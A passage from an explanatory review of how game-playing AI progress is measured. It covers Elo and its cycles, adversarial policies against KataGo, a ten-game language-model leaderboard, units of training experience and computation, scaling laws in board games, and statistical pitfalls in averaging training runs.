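Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues corrected this by giving each player two numbers that describe its style, in addition to its rating. The formula combines both players' styles, so a player can have an advantage against a particular opponent. The new predictions were 72%, 98% and 55%, with the right favourite each time. However, a single scale no longer describes the players fully, so a curve of the rating alone leaves out part of their strength.

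In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that many games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents ordinary strength, the kind that lets a player beat everyone below, and width represents the number of such cycles among players at that height. They prove that a wide class of games has this shape and test the idea on nine games.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in chess results grouped by rating. *JiangJun* (2023) analyses more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and finds the most cycles among players who win between 40% and 60% of their games. It also finds a cycle among successive versions of an AlphaZero program during training. On a learning curve, then, a later version may beat the one before it but lose to an older one. The middle of a curve calls for the most caution, because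 cycles are most common there. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that training needs a varied population of opponents, since an agent that practises only against its latest self may cycle through strategies without improving.

### The defeats of KataGo

Even very strong programs are open to such surprises, though the narrow upper end of the spinning top might suggest otherwise. One example is KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

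On those games alone, the formula would place the adversary about 600 points above KataGo. But the adversary is not a good Go player. It wins by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudges, and amateurs, who lose to KataGo, easily beat an early version of the adversary. Human experts also learned the method and used it to beat top programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's high rating accurately predicted its results against normal opponents. A rating is fitted to the games in the pool, so a weakness that no player in the pool exploits has no effect on it. More games of the same kind would make the rating more precise but would not reveal the weakness.

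The weakness has been hard to fix. KataGo's developers added examples of the dangerous positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, along with repeated training against new adversaries and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variations on that attack.

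### One rating for ten games

Plomecka and colleagues, with Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind as senior author, fit a single rating to results from ten games, including chess, checkers, poker, bargaining and a team word game. By November 2026, the 39 models had played 147,015 episodes.

The method reduces every episode to a win, a draw or a loss between two models. The games' incompatible point scales then no longer matter, but the margin of victory is lost. The method weights each episode by one divided by the number of episodes in its game, so every game has the same total influence. Without the weights, poker, with 29,932 episodes, would count more than three times as much as chess, with 8,838. One Bradley–Terry fit to the weighted results gives each model its overall rating.

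Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. The order at the top is fairly stable. The same four models remain the top four when Plomecka and colleagues leave out any one game. Only one of the six other ways they tried of combining the results changed the top four, moving GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The top three models had not yet played poker, so their ratings cover nine games.

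The overall rating summarizes reasonably well who tends to win across this set of games, but it is a poor guide to any single game. Carbon's overall rating is 68 points higher than Fable 5.2's, which implies an expected score of about 60% for Carbon. In Dots and Boxes, however, Carbon ranks last of the 39 models and Fable 5.2 ranks first, 907 points ahead, which implies an expected score of more than 99% for Fable 5.2.

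Two models can also reach the same overall rating by being strong in different games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than 4 rating points apart in the first snapshot. In four of the board games, Opus 5 won 54 of their direct matches, drew 1 and lost 13, but GPT-5.6 Sol won all eight of their chess games and took 118 of their 200 points at poker.

These differences compress the combined scale, because a model's strong games partly cancel its weak ones. The average gap between two models is 235 points within a single game and 92 points on the overall scale. The differences also make the rating depend on the choice of matches. To save money, the leaderboard schedules fewer games between models whose order is already clear. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and entering it again with an even higher share of close matches. The top three models came out 61 to 71 points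 below their actual ratings, although their play had not changed.

Weighting the games equally is also a choice. Half of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything, so skill at that kind of game has a large influence on the total, and adding a sixth would increase that influence. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that Elo has no built-in information about the task, and describes alternatives. One treats each game as a voter that ranks the agents, which avoids comparing the sizes of the gaps between them.

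Another is Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced to deal with duplicates. It imagines a contest in which one side picks agents and the other picks tasks, and weights each agent or task by its probability in that side's best strategy. A copied task then shares the original's weight instead of adding to it. When they applied the method to Atari results in 2018, the human reference tied with the best agents, even though DQN's mean human-normalised score had passed 200% three years earlier.

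## The horizontal axis: experience, time and computing power

AlphaGo Zero trained for 72 hours, but its thinking time over that period added up to about eight years. Many learning curves have the same ambiguity, because researchers measure training in several units: frames, agent steps, games, hours of play, elapsed time, computation and money. The first four measure experience, meaning how much of the game the system has played, while the other three measure the resources used to learn from that experience. A system that needs little experience may need a lot of computation, so it can appear to learn quickly when its progress is plotted against experience but slowly when plotted against computation.

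### Frames, steps, hours and games

An Atari game runs at 60 frames a second. Most agents choose an action once every four frames, so the usual budget for a long run, 200 million frames, is 50 million agent steps. At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames last 3.33 million seconds, or 926 hours, so a person would have to play for about 39 days without a break. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, for example, still uses this budget and reports five such runs per game.

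The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames. That is about 111 minutes of play, one five-hundredth of the longer budget. The "100k" counts steps, so a reader who mistakes it for frames underestimates the experience by a factor of four. *BarlowRL* (Cagatan and Akgun, 2023) wrongly describes the benchmark as a collection of 100,000 game episodes, which at three minutes each would be 5,000 hours.

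The number of games played works as a measure of experience when comparing learning curves for the same game, but not for different games, because their lengths differ. In the experiments by Neumann and Gros, the average game lasted about 25 moves in Connect Four, 17 in Pentago and 100 in Oware. A million games of Oware therefore contain about six times as many decisions as a million games of Pentago.

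### One run on several axes

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presents BBF, an agent designed for the Atari 100k budget. BBF learns repeatedly from stored experience. Its replay ratio, the number of learning updates per agent step, is 8, compared with 0.25 for DQN. An agent that reuses so little experience so often tends to overfit, learning accidents of that experience instead of the game. To counter this, BBF moves much of its network back towards random values every 40,000 updates, then learns again from the stored experience.

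After its 100,000 steps, BBF plays about as well as DQN did after a full run. The two budgets compare as follows:

| | DQN | BBF | DQN ÷ BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 200 million | 400,000 | 500 |
| Agent steps | 50 million | 100,000 | 500 |
| Play at normal speed | 926 hours | 111 minutes | 500 |
| Learning updates | 12.5 million | 800,000 | 16 |

BBF's advantage is 500-fold in experience but only about 16-fold in learning updates. The gap in computation is smaller still, because BBF has a much larger network and each update takes more computation. Elsewhere in the paper, Schwarzer and colleagues put DQN's practice at 256 hours instead of 926. The two figures may refer to different points on DQN's curve.

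Agents with identical experience can also differ widely in elapsed time and hardware. Schwarzer and colleagues compare four agents that each play for 111 minutes: BBF; SR-SPR, from which they developed BBF; EfficientZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game; and IRIS, which practises inside such a model. The last column gives elapsed time multiplied by the number of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the training.

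| Agent | Elapsed time | Hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 8.5 hours | 4 GPUs, about 512 processor cores | 34 |
| BBF | 10 hours | half a GPU, 1 processor | 5 |
| SR-SPR | about 24 hours | a quarter of a GPU, 1 processor | 6 |
| IRIS | a week | half a GPU | 84 |

EfficientZero finishes first because it uses the most hardware, but BBF needs the fewest GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, renting the GPUs for one run would cost $10 for BBF, $68 for EfficientZero and $168 for IRIS.

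The amount of computation in a GPU-hour also depends on the chip. The agent in *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) trains in 1.5 hours on an A100. To compare agents, the paper assumes that an A100 is twice as fast as the older V100, and a V100 twice as fast as a P100. By that rule, the same run would take 3 hours on a V100 and 6 on a P100.

When an agent practises inside a learned model, often called a world model, most of its practice is not counted on the experience axis. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that such an agent uses real play only to build the model, and does its trial and error inside it. The games it plays inside the model count as computation, however many there are.

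Which unit matters most depends on the relative costs of running the network and the game. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, treat the total cost of a run as proportional to (*N* + *N*_e) × *E*, where *N* is the size of the network, *E* is the number of interactions with the game, and *N*_e is the size of a network that would cost as much to run as the game does for one interaction. Atari games take very little computing power to run, so *N* dominates, and an agent that saves experience by using a bigger network may have a higher total cost. For a robot, *N*_e is large, so experience is well worth saving.

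### What players know at zero

A player may already have useful knowledge when a learning curve starts at zero experience. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues gave 40 people a simple platform game without instructions. The players finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. The researchers then redrew the game with unfamiliar textures but kept its structure, and another 40 people needed two minutes and 6,500 actions. A learning agent needed about 4 million actions for each version, roughly 1,300 times as many as people in the first and 600 times as many in the second. The human advantage roughly halved, although neither the agent nor the rules had changed.

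Dubey and colleagues then built a larger game with a key, a door, ladders and enemies, and recruited 120 new players for each version:

| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
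| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues about objects removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the hardest version, so many players gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty. General expectations (for example, that a distinct object is worth investigating) helped players more than specific ones (for example, that keys open doors).

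If prior knowledge explains much of the human advantage, a program with similar knowledge should also learn quickly. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, using 90 simple video games and recordings of 300 people playing them. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the levels completed per step. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. EMPA, a program with built-in knowledge about objects, goals and what happens on contact, was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 games.

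EMPA started with advantages that were unusually well matched to the test. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a screen image, and it represents possible rules in the same language that defines the games. The experiment is good evidence that suitable knowledge can close the gap in these games, but much weaker evidence that EMPA could learn from pixels or cope with very different rules. Double DQN was also at a disadvantage because it was still moving at random during its first 1,000 actions, and people usually finished within that number.

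Hilton and colleagues estimate how much more experience a network needs than a person in two other games. In the space shooter StarPilot, slowed to three frames a second, a person averages about 20 points after a few episodes. They extrapolate that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to match this, about 10,000 times as many as a person. For the battle game Dota 2, they roughly estimate a factor of 100 to 1,000. They consider the Dota 2 comparison fairer because the agent receives organised information about the game and doesn't have to learn to see. They also expect smaller gaps for networks with useful earlier training.

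Language models are trained on a great deal of text before they play their first move. That text may include a game's rules, strategy guides and players' discussions, so a high start on a model's practice curve could reflect this earlier training, skill at new games or both. This is one reason Li and colleagues wrote new games for their benchmark.

The experience axis doesn't count what researchers learn from earlier experiments on the same games, though this knowledge benefits even agents that start with random weights. In Freeway, an agent scores only when its chicken crosses a road, which random play almost never achieves within the Atari 100k budget. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) chose its agent's exploration settings with this in mind. The agent scored 6.4, compared with 0 for several rivals and 30 for the human reference.

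### Sample efficiency on Atari 100k

The Atari 100k benchmark covers 26 games that don't require advanced exploration or memory. It compares program and person after similar amounts of play, though not with similar knowledge. Cagatan and Akgun list scores for the early agents, and *MINT* (2026) for the last two:

| Agent | Year | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 2019 | 19% | 18% |
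| DrQ | 2020 | 21% | 22% |
| SPR | 2020 | 40% | 34% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 112% | 102% |
| BBF | 2023 | 88% | 103% |

DER is Rainbow with settings better suited to limited game experience, so some of the apparent inefficiency of earlier agents came from settings chosen for long runs. SPR also learns to predict how its internal description of the game will change, which gives it something to learn from even when it scores no points. EfficientZero and BBF use similar predictions.

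An agent can have an interquartile mean above 100% without beating the tester in most games. EfficientZero was ahead in 14 of the 26 games, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). BBF was ahead in 12, according to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to simulated robot control and beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks across Atari and control benchmarks. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still described EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on Atari 100k. Among world-model agents that don't search ahead, *DyMoDreamer* reports a mean of 157% and a median of 71%, compared with 125% and 49% for DreamerV3. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110% for a single model that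 plays all the games, while STORM, an earlier world-model agent, scored 114%.

One of the newest results uses experience more efficiently than BBF but requires more computation. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their predictions. At a replay ratio of 2, this raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% but took 8.1 times as many GPU-hours. A single BBF network enlarged to about the same total size scored 72% and took 14 times as many GPU-hours as the original.

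Extra updates may achieve the same gain with less computation than extra networks. Judging by the training figures that Schwarzer and colleagues give, BBF needs about four times as much computation at a replay ratio of 8 as at 2, and at 8 it scores about 103%. The comparison is only rough because the scores come from different laboratories. BBF's score at 100,000 steps can be 84% or 103%, depending on how much computation goes into each step.

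An algorithm that leads at 100,000 steps may not keep its lead. When Schwarzer and colleagues continued training to a million steps, SR-SPR lost its advantage over SPR, while BBF kept improving and matched the performance that Rainbow needs 20 million steps to reach.

### Hex: one slope for seven board sizes

The amount of training has been hard to compare between games. The best evidence for a regular relationship between training and performance comes from studies of scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to network size, experience or computation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex has the same rules at every board size, so Jones could vary the difficulty by using boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

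Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents of different sizes, saved 2,800 versions of them and had the versions play one another. A program that plays perfectly on these boards fixed the top of the scale at 0 Elo. For each board size, Jones then took the best rating that any agent had reached with a given amount of computation. Between random and perfect play, these best ratings follow

Elo = 510 log₁₀ *C* − 430 *b* − 4,400

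where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and *b* is the length of the board's side. Ten times as much computation adds about 510 points on every board. Each extra row and column costs 430 points, and making up for it takes about seven times as much computation. Perfect play on the 9×9 board therefore needs more than 100,000 times as much computation as on the 3×3 board.

The formula assumes that all seven boards have the same slope. The evidence for this assumption is that the formula fits well and that a fit to the small boards predicts the results on larger ones, with smaller errors as Jones adds more boards. Jones also tested every agent against a single strong opponent to check whether cycles among the agents had distorted the ratings. The results were noisier but had a similar form, with a slope of 600 instead of 510.

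Computation during play can replace computation during training. For every tenfold increase in training, an agent could search about 15 times less during play and keep the same rating, until it was hardly searching at all. A horizontal axis that shows only training computation therefore leaves out part of the computation needed to reach a given strength.

### Connect Four, Pentago and the exceptions

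Neumann and Gros looked for the same pattern in different games. In terms of the Bradley–Terry strength *γ*, they found

*γ* ∝ *N*^*α*_N and *γ* ∝ *C*^*α*_C

The first formula applies to networks of size *N* trained until they stop improving. The second applies to networks of the best size for each amount of computation *C*. Elo equals 400 log₁₀ *γ*, so a straight line on an Elo plot with a logarithmic horizontal axis corresponds to a power law in strength, and each tenfold increase in computation adds 400 *α*_C Elo points.

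| | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for network size, *α*_N | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 | – |
| Exponent for computation, *α*_C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | about 1.3 |
| Elo points per tenfold computation | 220 | 220 | 148 | about 510 |

The slopes for Connect Four and Pentago match, even though a player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. But the slope for Hex is more than twice as steep. Neumann and Gros don't know whether the game or the design of the networks explains the difference, because Jones varied the number of layers and they did not. They also tested only small networks, with layers of 4 to 256 units. Nobody knows whether the Connect Four and Pentago trend holds for Go, chess and shogi. If it does, the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were up to 100 times too small for their training budgets.

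In Oware, the trend reversed for the largest networks, which played worse than medium-sized ones. Neumann and Gros first suspected that the way the program encodes the board was the cause. Their 2024 paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, reports the same reversal in checkers and proposes a different explanation, based on how often each position occurs.

Zipf's law says that the frequency of the *n*th most common item is proportional to 1/*n*^*α*. With *α* = 1, the tenth most common item appears one-tenth as often as the most common. Words in ordinary text follow this law, as do positions in Connect Four and Pentago, with *α* between about 0.8 and 1.0. In games, the pattern arises largely from branching. Every game contains the opening position, a fraction of games contain each first move, and a smaller fraction contain each reply, so even random play produces roughly this pattern.

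The networks predicted the winner most accurately in the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to calculate. Larger networks were more accurate overall. If networks learn positions roughly in order of frequency, and the frequencies follow a power law, larger networks should bring steady gains. Changing how randomly the agents moved during test games changed the frequency pattern and the exponent for network size together, which supports this explanation. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that no complete theory yet connects these frequencies to Elo.

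Oware and checkers differ in that pieces leave the board, and many games therefore end in the same few positions. In Oware, the largest network kept getting better at these endings but got worse at openings. The gain is worth less than the loss, since even a simple search can handle most endings. The repeated end positions may have caused the decline, but this explanation is tentative because removing all late positions from training did not solve the problem.

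### Games without a natural scale

Video games seldom have a measure like Elo that rises smoothly with computation. In StarPilot, an agent gets 1 point per enemy and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Reaching an average score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill, so the learning curve is uneven.

Hilton and colleagues therefore replace the score with intrinsic performance, the smallest amount of computation with which any network in a family can be expected to reach that score. Suppose the cheapest network to average 10 points needs 100 units of computation, and the cheapest to average 20 needs 130. An agent that improves from 10 to 20 has doubled its score but raised its intrinsic performance by only 30%. For networks of size *N* after *E* interactions, intrinsic performance *I* follows

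*I*^(−*β*) = (*N*_c / *N*)^*α*_N + (*E*_c / *E*)^*α*_E

where the remaining symbols are constants fitted to each game. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as it gains experience, so whichever is larger holds performance back.

Hilton and colleagues tested the formula on StarPilot and two other small video games, each at two difficulty levels, on one-against-one Dota 2, and on a handwritten-digit labelling task. It fitted all of these once the researchers left out the start of training. They chose the small games partly because their curves are less noisy than most, and they don't trust the exact exponents. The formula also can't predict scores higher than any the networks have reached, because it doesn't convert intrinsic performance into points.

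In these plots, the most efficient networks lie on a straight line by definition, because the vertical axis measures their performance by the computation they used. The empirical finding is how network size and experience trade off. Equal intrinsic performance in two games means that the most efficient networks needed the same amount of computation to reach those levels of play, but it does not show whether the agents have learned anything in common.

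The same limit applies to the board games. Jones trained separate networks for each size of Hex board, and Neumann and Gros trained separate networks for Connect Four and Pentago. Similar exponents mean that strength responds similarly to extra computation in each game, but they are not evidence that a Connect Four network could play Pentago or would learn it faster than an untrained network.

Tasks with similar exponents can require very different amounts of training. Hilton and colleagues found very similar exponents for the simplest form of the digit task and for Dota 2, but a network of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use computation efficiently.

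## Averaging over training runs and over games

Most scores and curves reported for game-playing AI are averages over several training runs, many games, or both. An average can hide large differences between runs and can give a learning curve a shape that no single run has.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. Only the random seed differed between runs. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted the average of each group. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a probability of 0.0016 for such a difference arising by chance.

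That probability is too small to take literally, because there are only 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and even the most uneven split comes up about once in 126 random tries. Still, a paper that presented one group as a new method and the other as an old one would have reported an improvement that did not exist. Five runs was not unusually few, since according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five or fewer.

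Atari scores also vary between training runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five games and rescaled each game's scores to run from 0% to 100%. On average, the gap between a poor run (the 5th percentile) and a good one (the 95th) was 17 percentage points for DQN and 14 for Rainbow. But poor Rainbow runs averaged 49% and good DQN runs 28%, so a few runs of each would show that Rainbow is better. Telling apart two versions of Rainbow whose scores differ by a few points would take far more runs.

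### Best runs, smoothing and the shaded band

Some researchers report only their best runs. Suppose a method is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. Its runs average 50, but the best of five averages about 83 and the best of ten about 91. The top five of ten average about 73. Henderson and colleagues found that selecting the top few runs was not uncommon in published work, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases include tools for finding the best seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can also make this mistake without noticing, because trying many seeds and keeping one amounts to making many comparisons and reporting the luckiest.

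Smoothing averages neighbouring points within a single run. It makes a noisy curve easier to read but changes its shape. If an agent's score jumps from 0 to 100 at episode 500 and each plotted point is the average of the last 100 episodes, the curve climbs steadily until about episode 600. If the score later falls to 0 for ten episodes, the curve dips by only 10 points.

The shaded band around an average curve can mean several things. For five runs that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the mean is 30 and the usual bands are:

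| Band | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 23 | 37 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 46 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 10 | 50 |
| Worst run to best run | 10 | 50 |

The standard deviation describes how far apart the runs are. The standard error and the confidence interval describe how precisely the mean is estimated, so they shrink as runs are added. With 100 runs and the same spread, the standard deviation would still be about 16, but the standard error would fall from 7 to 1.6. A narrow standard-error or confidence band doesn't mean that the next run will land near the line.

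Even the standard deviation can mislead when some runs fail completely. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO, a widely used algorithm, 100 times to swing a simulated pendulum upright. About 30% of the runs failed, and the band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach them. In a simplified version, 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0, so the mean is 560 and the band extends from about 193 to 927. No run scores near 560, and the failures lie outside the band. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend drawing every run faintly and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

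### Many games and few runs

Averaging over games adds another source of error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in the Atari 100k benchmark. They then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a laboratory with only a few runs might have reported.

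The median scores varied so much from sample to sample that a reliable median required about 50 to 100 runs per game. Most published results used only three or five runs. When Agarwal and colleagues artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to see the improvement clearly in the median, and they needed 100 runs when they raised the scores by 10%.

The median over games is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an agent always scores 50% in one game and always 100% in another, while in a third it scores 0% or 100% with equal probability. Its true averages are 50%, 100% and 50%, so the true median is 50%. With one run per game, the median is 50% half the time and 100% the other half, so its expected value is 75%. For SPR, Agarwal and colleagues found that the expected median shifted by 3 percentage points between 5 runs and 100 runs. SPR's advantage over the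 rival agent DrQ was about 8 points.

Five runs per game on the full Atari set, at the standard length, take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend statistics that extract more information from a few runs, rather than simply adding more runs.

### Interquartile means, intervals and profiles

A small example shows how these statistics work. An agent has played four games, with two runs in each, and has these human-normalised scores:

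| Game | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 130% |
| D | 90% | 1,200% |

The interquartile mean pools all eight scores, drops the lowest two and the highest two, and averages the rest. Here the remaining scores are 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%, which average 60%. The ordinary mean is 198%, mostly because of one run in game D. The median of the four game averages is 62.5%.

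If the agent's second run in game A had scored 0% instead of 40%, the median would not change, but the interquartile mean would fall to 52.5%. The interquartile mean uses more of the data than the median, so it varies less between samples. But it may not reflect complete failure in up to a quarter of the games. The optimality gap, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend as a robust alternative to the mean, reflects such failures.

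A bootstrap confidence interval estimates how much the result might change with new seeds. For each game, the researcher draws two runs from that game's two, allowing repeats, then recalculates the interquartile mean. One draw might use game A's second run twice, both runs of game B, game C's first run twice and both runs of game D, which gives 52.5%. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Here it can't extend below 35%, the result of drawing only the worse run of every game, or above 90%, the result of drawing only the better run. Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but about right with ten.

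Each draw changes the training runs but keeps the same four games, so the interval reflects variation between seeds on those games, not how results would vary on other games.

A performance profile shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. In the example, 7 of the 8 runs are above 0%, 4 are above 50%, 2 are above 100% and 1 is above 1,000%. One agent's profile may be higher at every threshold, but often the profiles cross. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison on the full-length Atari benchmark, IQN had more runs above 200% than Rainbow, but Rainbow was ahead at lower thresholds. Which agent is better then depends on whether the reader cares more about very high scores or about avoiding low ones.

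The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one agent beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game. Suppose three runs of agent X score 10, 20 and 60 in a game, and three runs of agent Y score 15, 25 and 30. X has the higher mean, 30 against 23, but wins only 4 of the 9 pairings, or 44%, because the measure ignores the margin of each win. Averaging this percentage over all games gives the probability of improvement.

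### Published rankings that changed

With these tools, Agarwal and colleagues went back over several published comparisons:

| Published result | Finding on reanalysis |
|---|---|
| OTR ahead of DER (Atari 100k) | DER may be better |
| CURL ahead of DER (Atari 100k) | Strong support for DER being better |
| SUNRISE ahead of DER (Atari 100k) | A different scoring method explains much of the gain |
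| M-IQN ahead of Rainbow (full-length Atari) | The intervals overlap heavily |
| C51 well ahead of DQN (full-length Atari) | The intervals overlap heavily when DQN uses a newer training procedure |
| UCB-DrAC ahead of PLR (Procgen, a set of 16 video games) | A 40–50% probability of improvement |

CURL had an advantage over DER because CURL's developers reported the best evaluation result reached during training, while DER's published score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by its best result during training too, it finished far above CURL's published result.

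The evidence against the other rankings is weaker. A direct comparison of two agents needs an interval for the difference between them, because overlapping intervals do not prove that the agents are equally good. For M-IQN and C51, the reanalysis shows that the published evidence was not enough to support the claimed lead.

### Practice in 2026

These recommendations have since become common. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* introduces Wayfarer, an agent that teaches itself reusable skills such as climbing down a ladder. The paper scores each of Wayfarer's five 200-million-frame runs per game by its average return over the last 10% of training, or 20 million frames. One lucky episode at the end therefore has little effect. The paper also reports 95% bootstrap intervals and draws the individual runs faintly behind each curve.

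Wayfarer's mean is 54%, its interquartile mean 65% and its median 69%. The mean is low partly because Wayfarer scores about −99% on Skiing, far worse than random play. As a check, the paper also calculates the area under each learning curve, which reverses the order of Rainbow and IQN. Wayfarer roughly matches DreamerV3 on final scores, but by area it is level or ahead on every summary statistic.

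Even with five runs, one failed run can make the mean much lower than the median. DQN's median score in Freeway is 27.9 and its mean is 22.4. Four runs near 28 and one at 0 would produce these values.

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) also uses five seeds, on 13 Atari games with 40 million frames each. It tests whether an agent learns better when it receives the positions of objects relative to the player instead of on the screen. The interquartile mean rose from 54% to 110%. The interval for the difference itself is 49 to 63 points, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the gain on these 13 games.

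### Sudden jumps that average to a smooth curve

More runs make an average curve more precise, but they don't make it a better picture of how any one agent learns. Suppose ten agents each score 0 until they discover the right strategy, then score 1 from that moment on. They make the discovery after 10, 25, 35, 42, 48, 52, 58, 65, 75 and 90 hours. The average is then:

| Hours | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
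|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

None of the agents learned slowly at first, sped up and then levelled off, although the gradual S-shaped curve of their averages suggests that they did. At hour 50 the average is 0.5 because five agents score 1 and five score 0. Averaging over 1,000 agents would make the curve smoother but no less misleading.

The same thing happens if the ten curves belong to ten games instead of ten agents. An average of 0.7 could mean that an agent plays every game moderately well, or that it has mastered seven games and learned nothing in the other three. From the average curve, one would expect more training to bring steady gains in every game, but the three unsolved games may show no progress.

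Psychologists have long known about this problem. In the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*, Krechevsky insisted that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying individuals. William Estes gave the classic warning in 1956. As *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* summarises it, an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves, so it generally can't reveal their form. Averaging is sometimes harmless, as when ten straight lines average to a straight line, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the individual curves had the same shape.

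Animal experiments raised the same problem. *The acquisition of conditioned responding* describes a case in which every animal that has not yet learned is equally likely to learn suddenly at any moment. If the chance is 10% per session, 10% of the animals have learned after one session, 19% after two and 27% after three. The group's average follows the smooth curve that standard theories of gradual learning predict, even though each animal learned all at once. Gallistel and colleagues argued in 2004 that only the records of individual animals can show the true shape of the learning curve.

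Averaging can also change the mathematical form of a curve that really is gradual. Psychologists long described practice with a power law, in which improvement keeps slowing down. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that this was partly a result of averaging, and that individuals follow an exponential curve, closing a constant share of the remaining gap in each period. If person *i* learns at rate *λ*_i, the gap left after time *t* is e^(−*λ*_i *t*). When the rates themselves follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the average gap is exactly

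1 / (1 + *t*)

which is a power law. The group seems to slow down because the fast learners finish first, and the gap that remains belongs mostly to slow learners. A power law fitted to an average over many games is therefore not evidence that progress in any one game follows a power law.

Later studies found more complicated learning curves, but they still don't support treating the average as typical of individuals. *Refining the Law of Practice* found most support for a delayed exponential, with a slow start before the main improvement. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes data from four tasks in which the group curves fitted a power law very well, but only 14% to 22% of individuals were best described by a smooth curve. The rest improved at least partly in steps.

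The simplest remedy is to plot each run separately. Researchers can also align the runs at the point where each first passes a chosen score, which shows whether the rise was fast or slow. When scores are noisy, aligning them this way makes learning look somewhat more sudden than it was, because a lucky episode may have carried a run past the threshold.

### Five games in place of 57

Every summary gives some games more weight than others, and even an equally weighted average counts a skill twice if two games in the suite test it.

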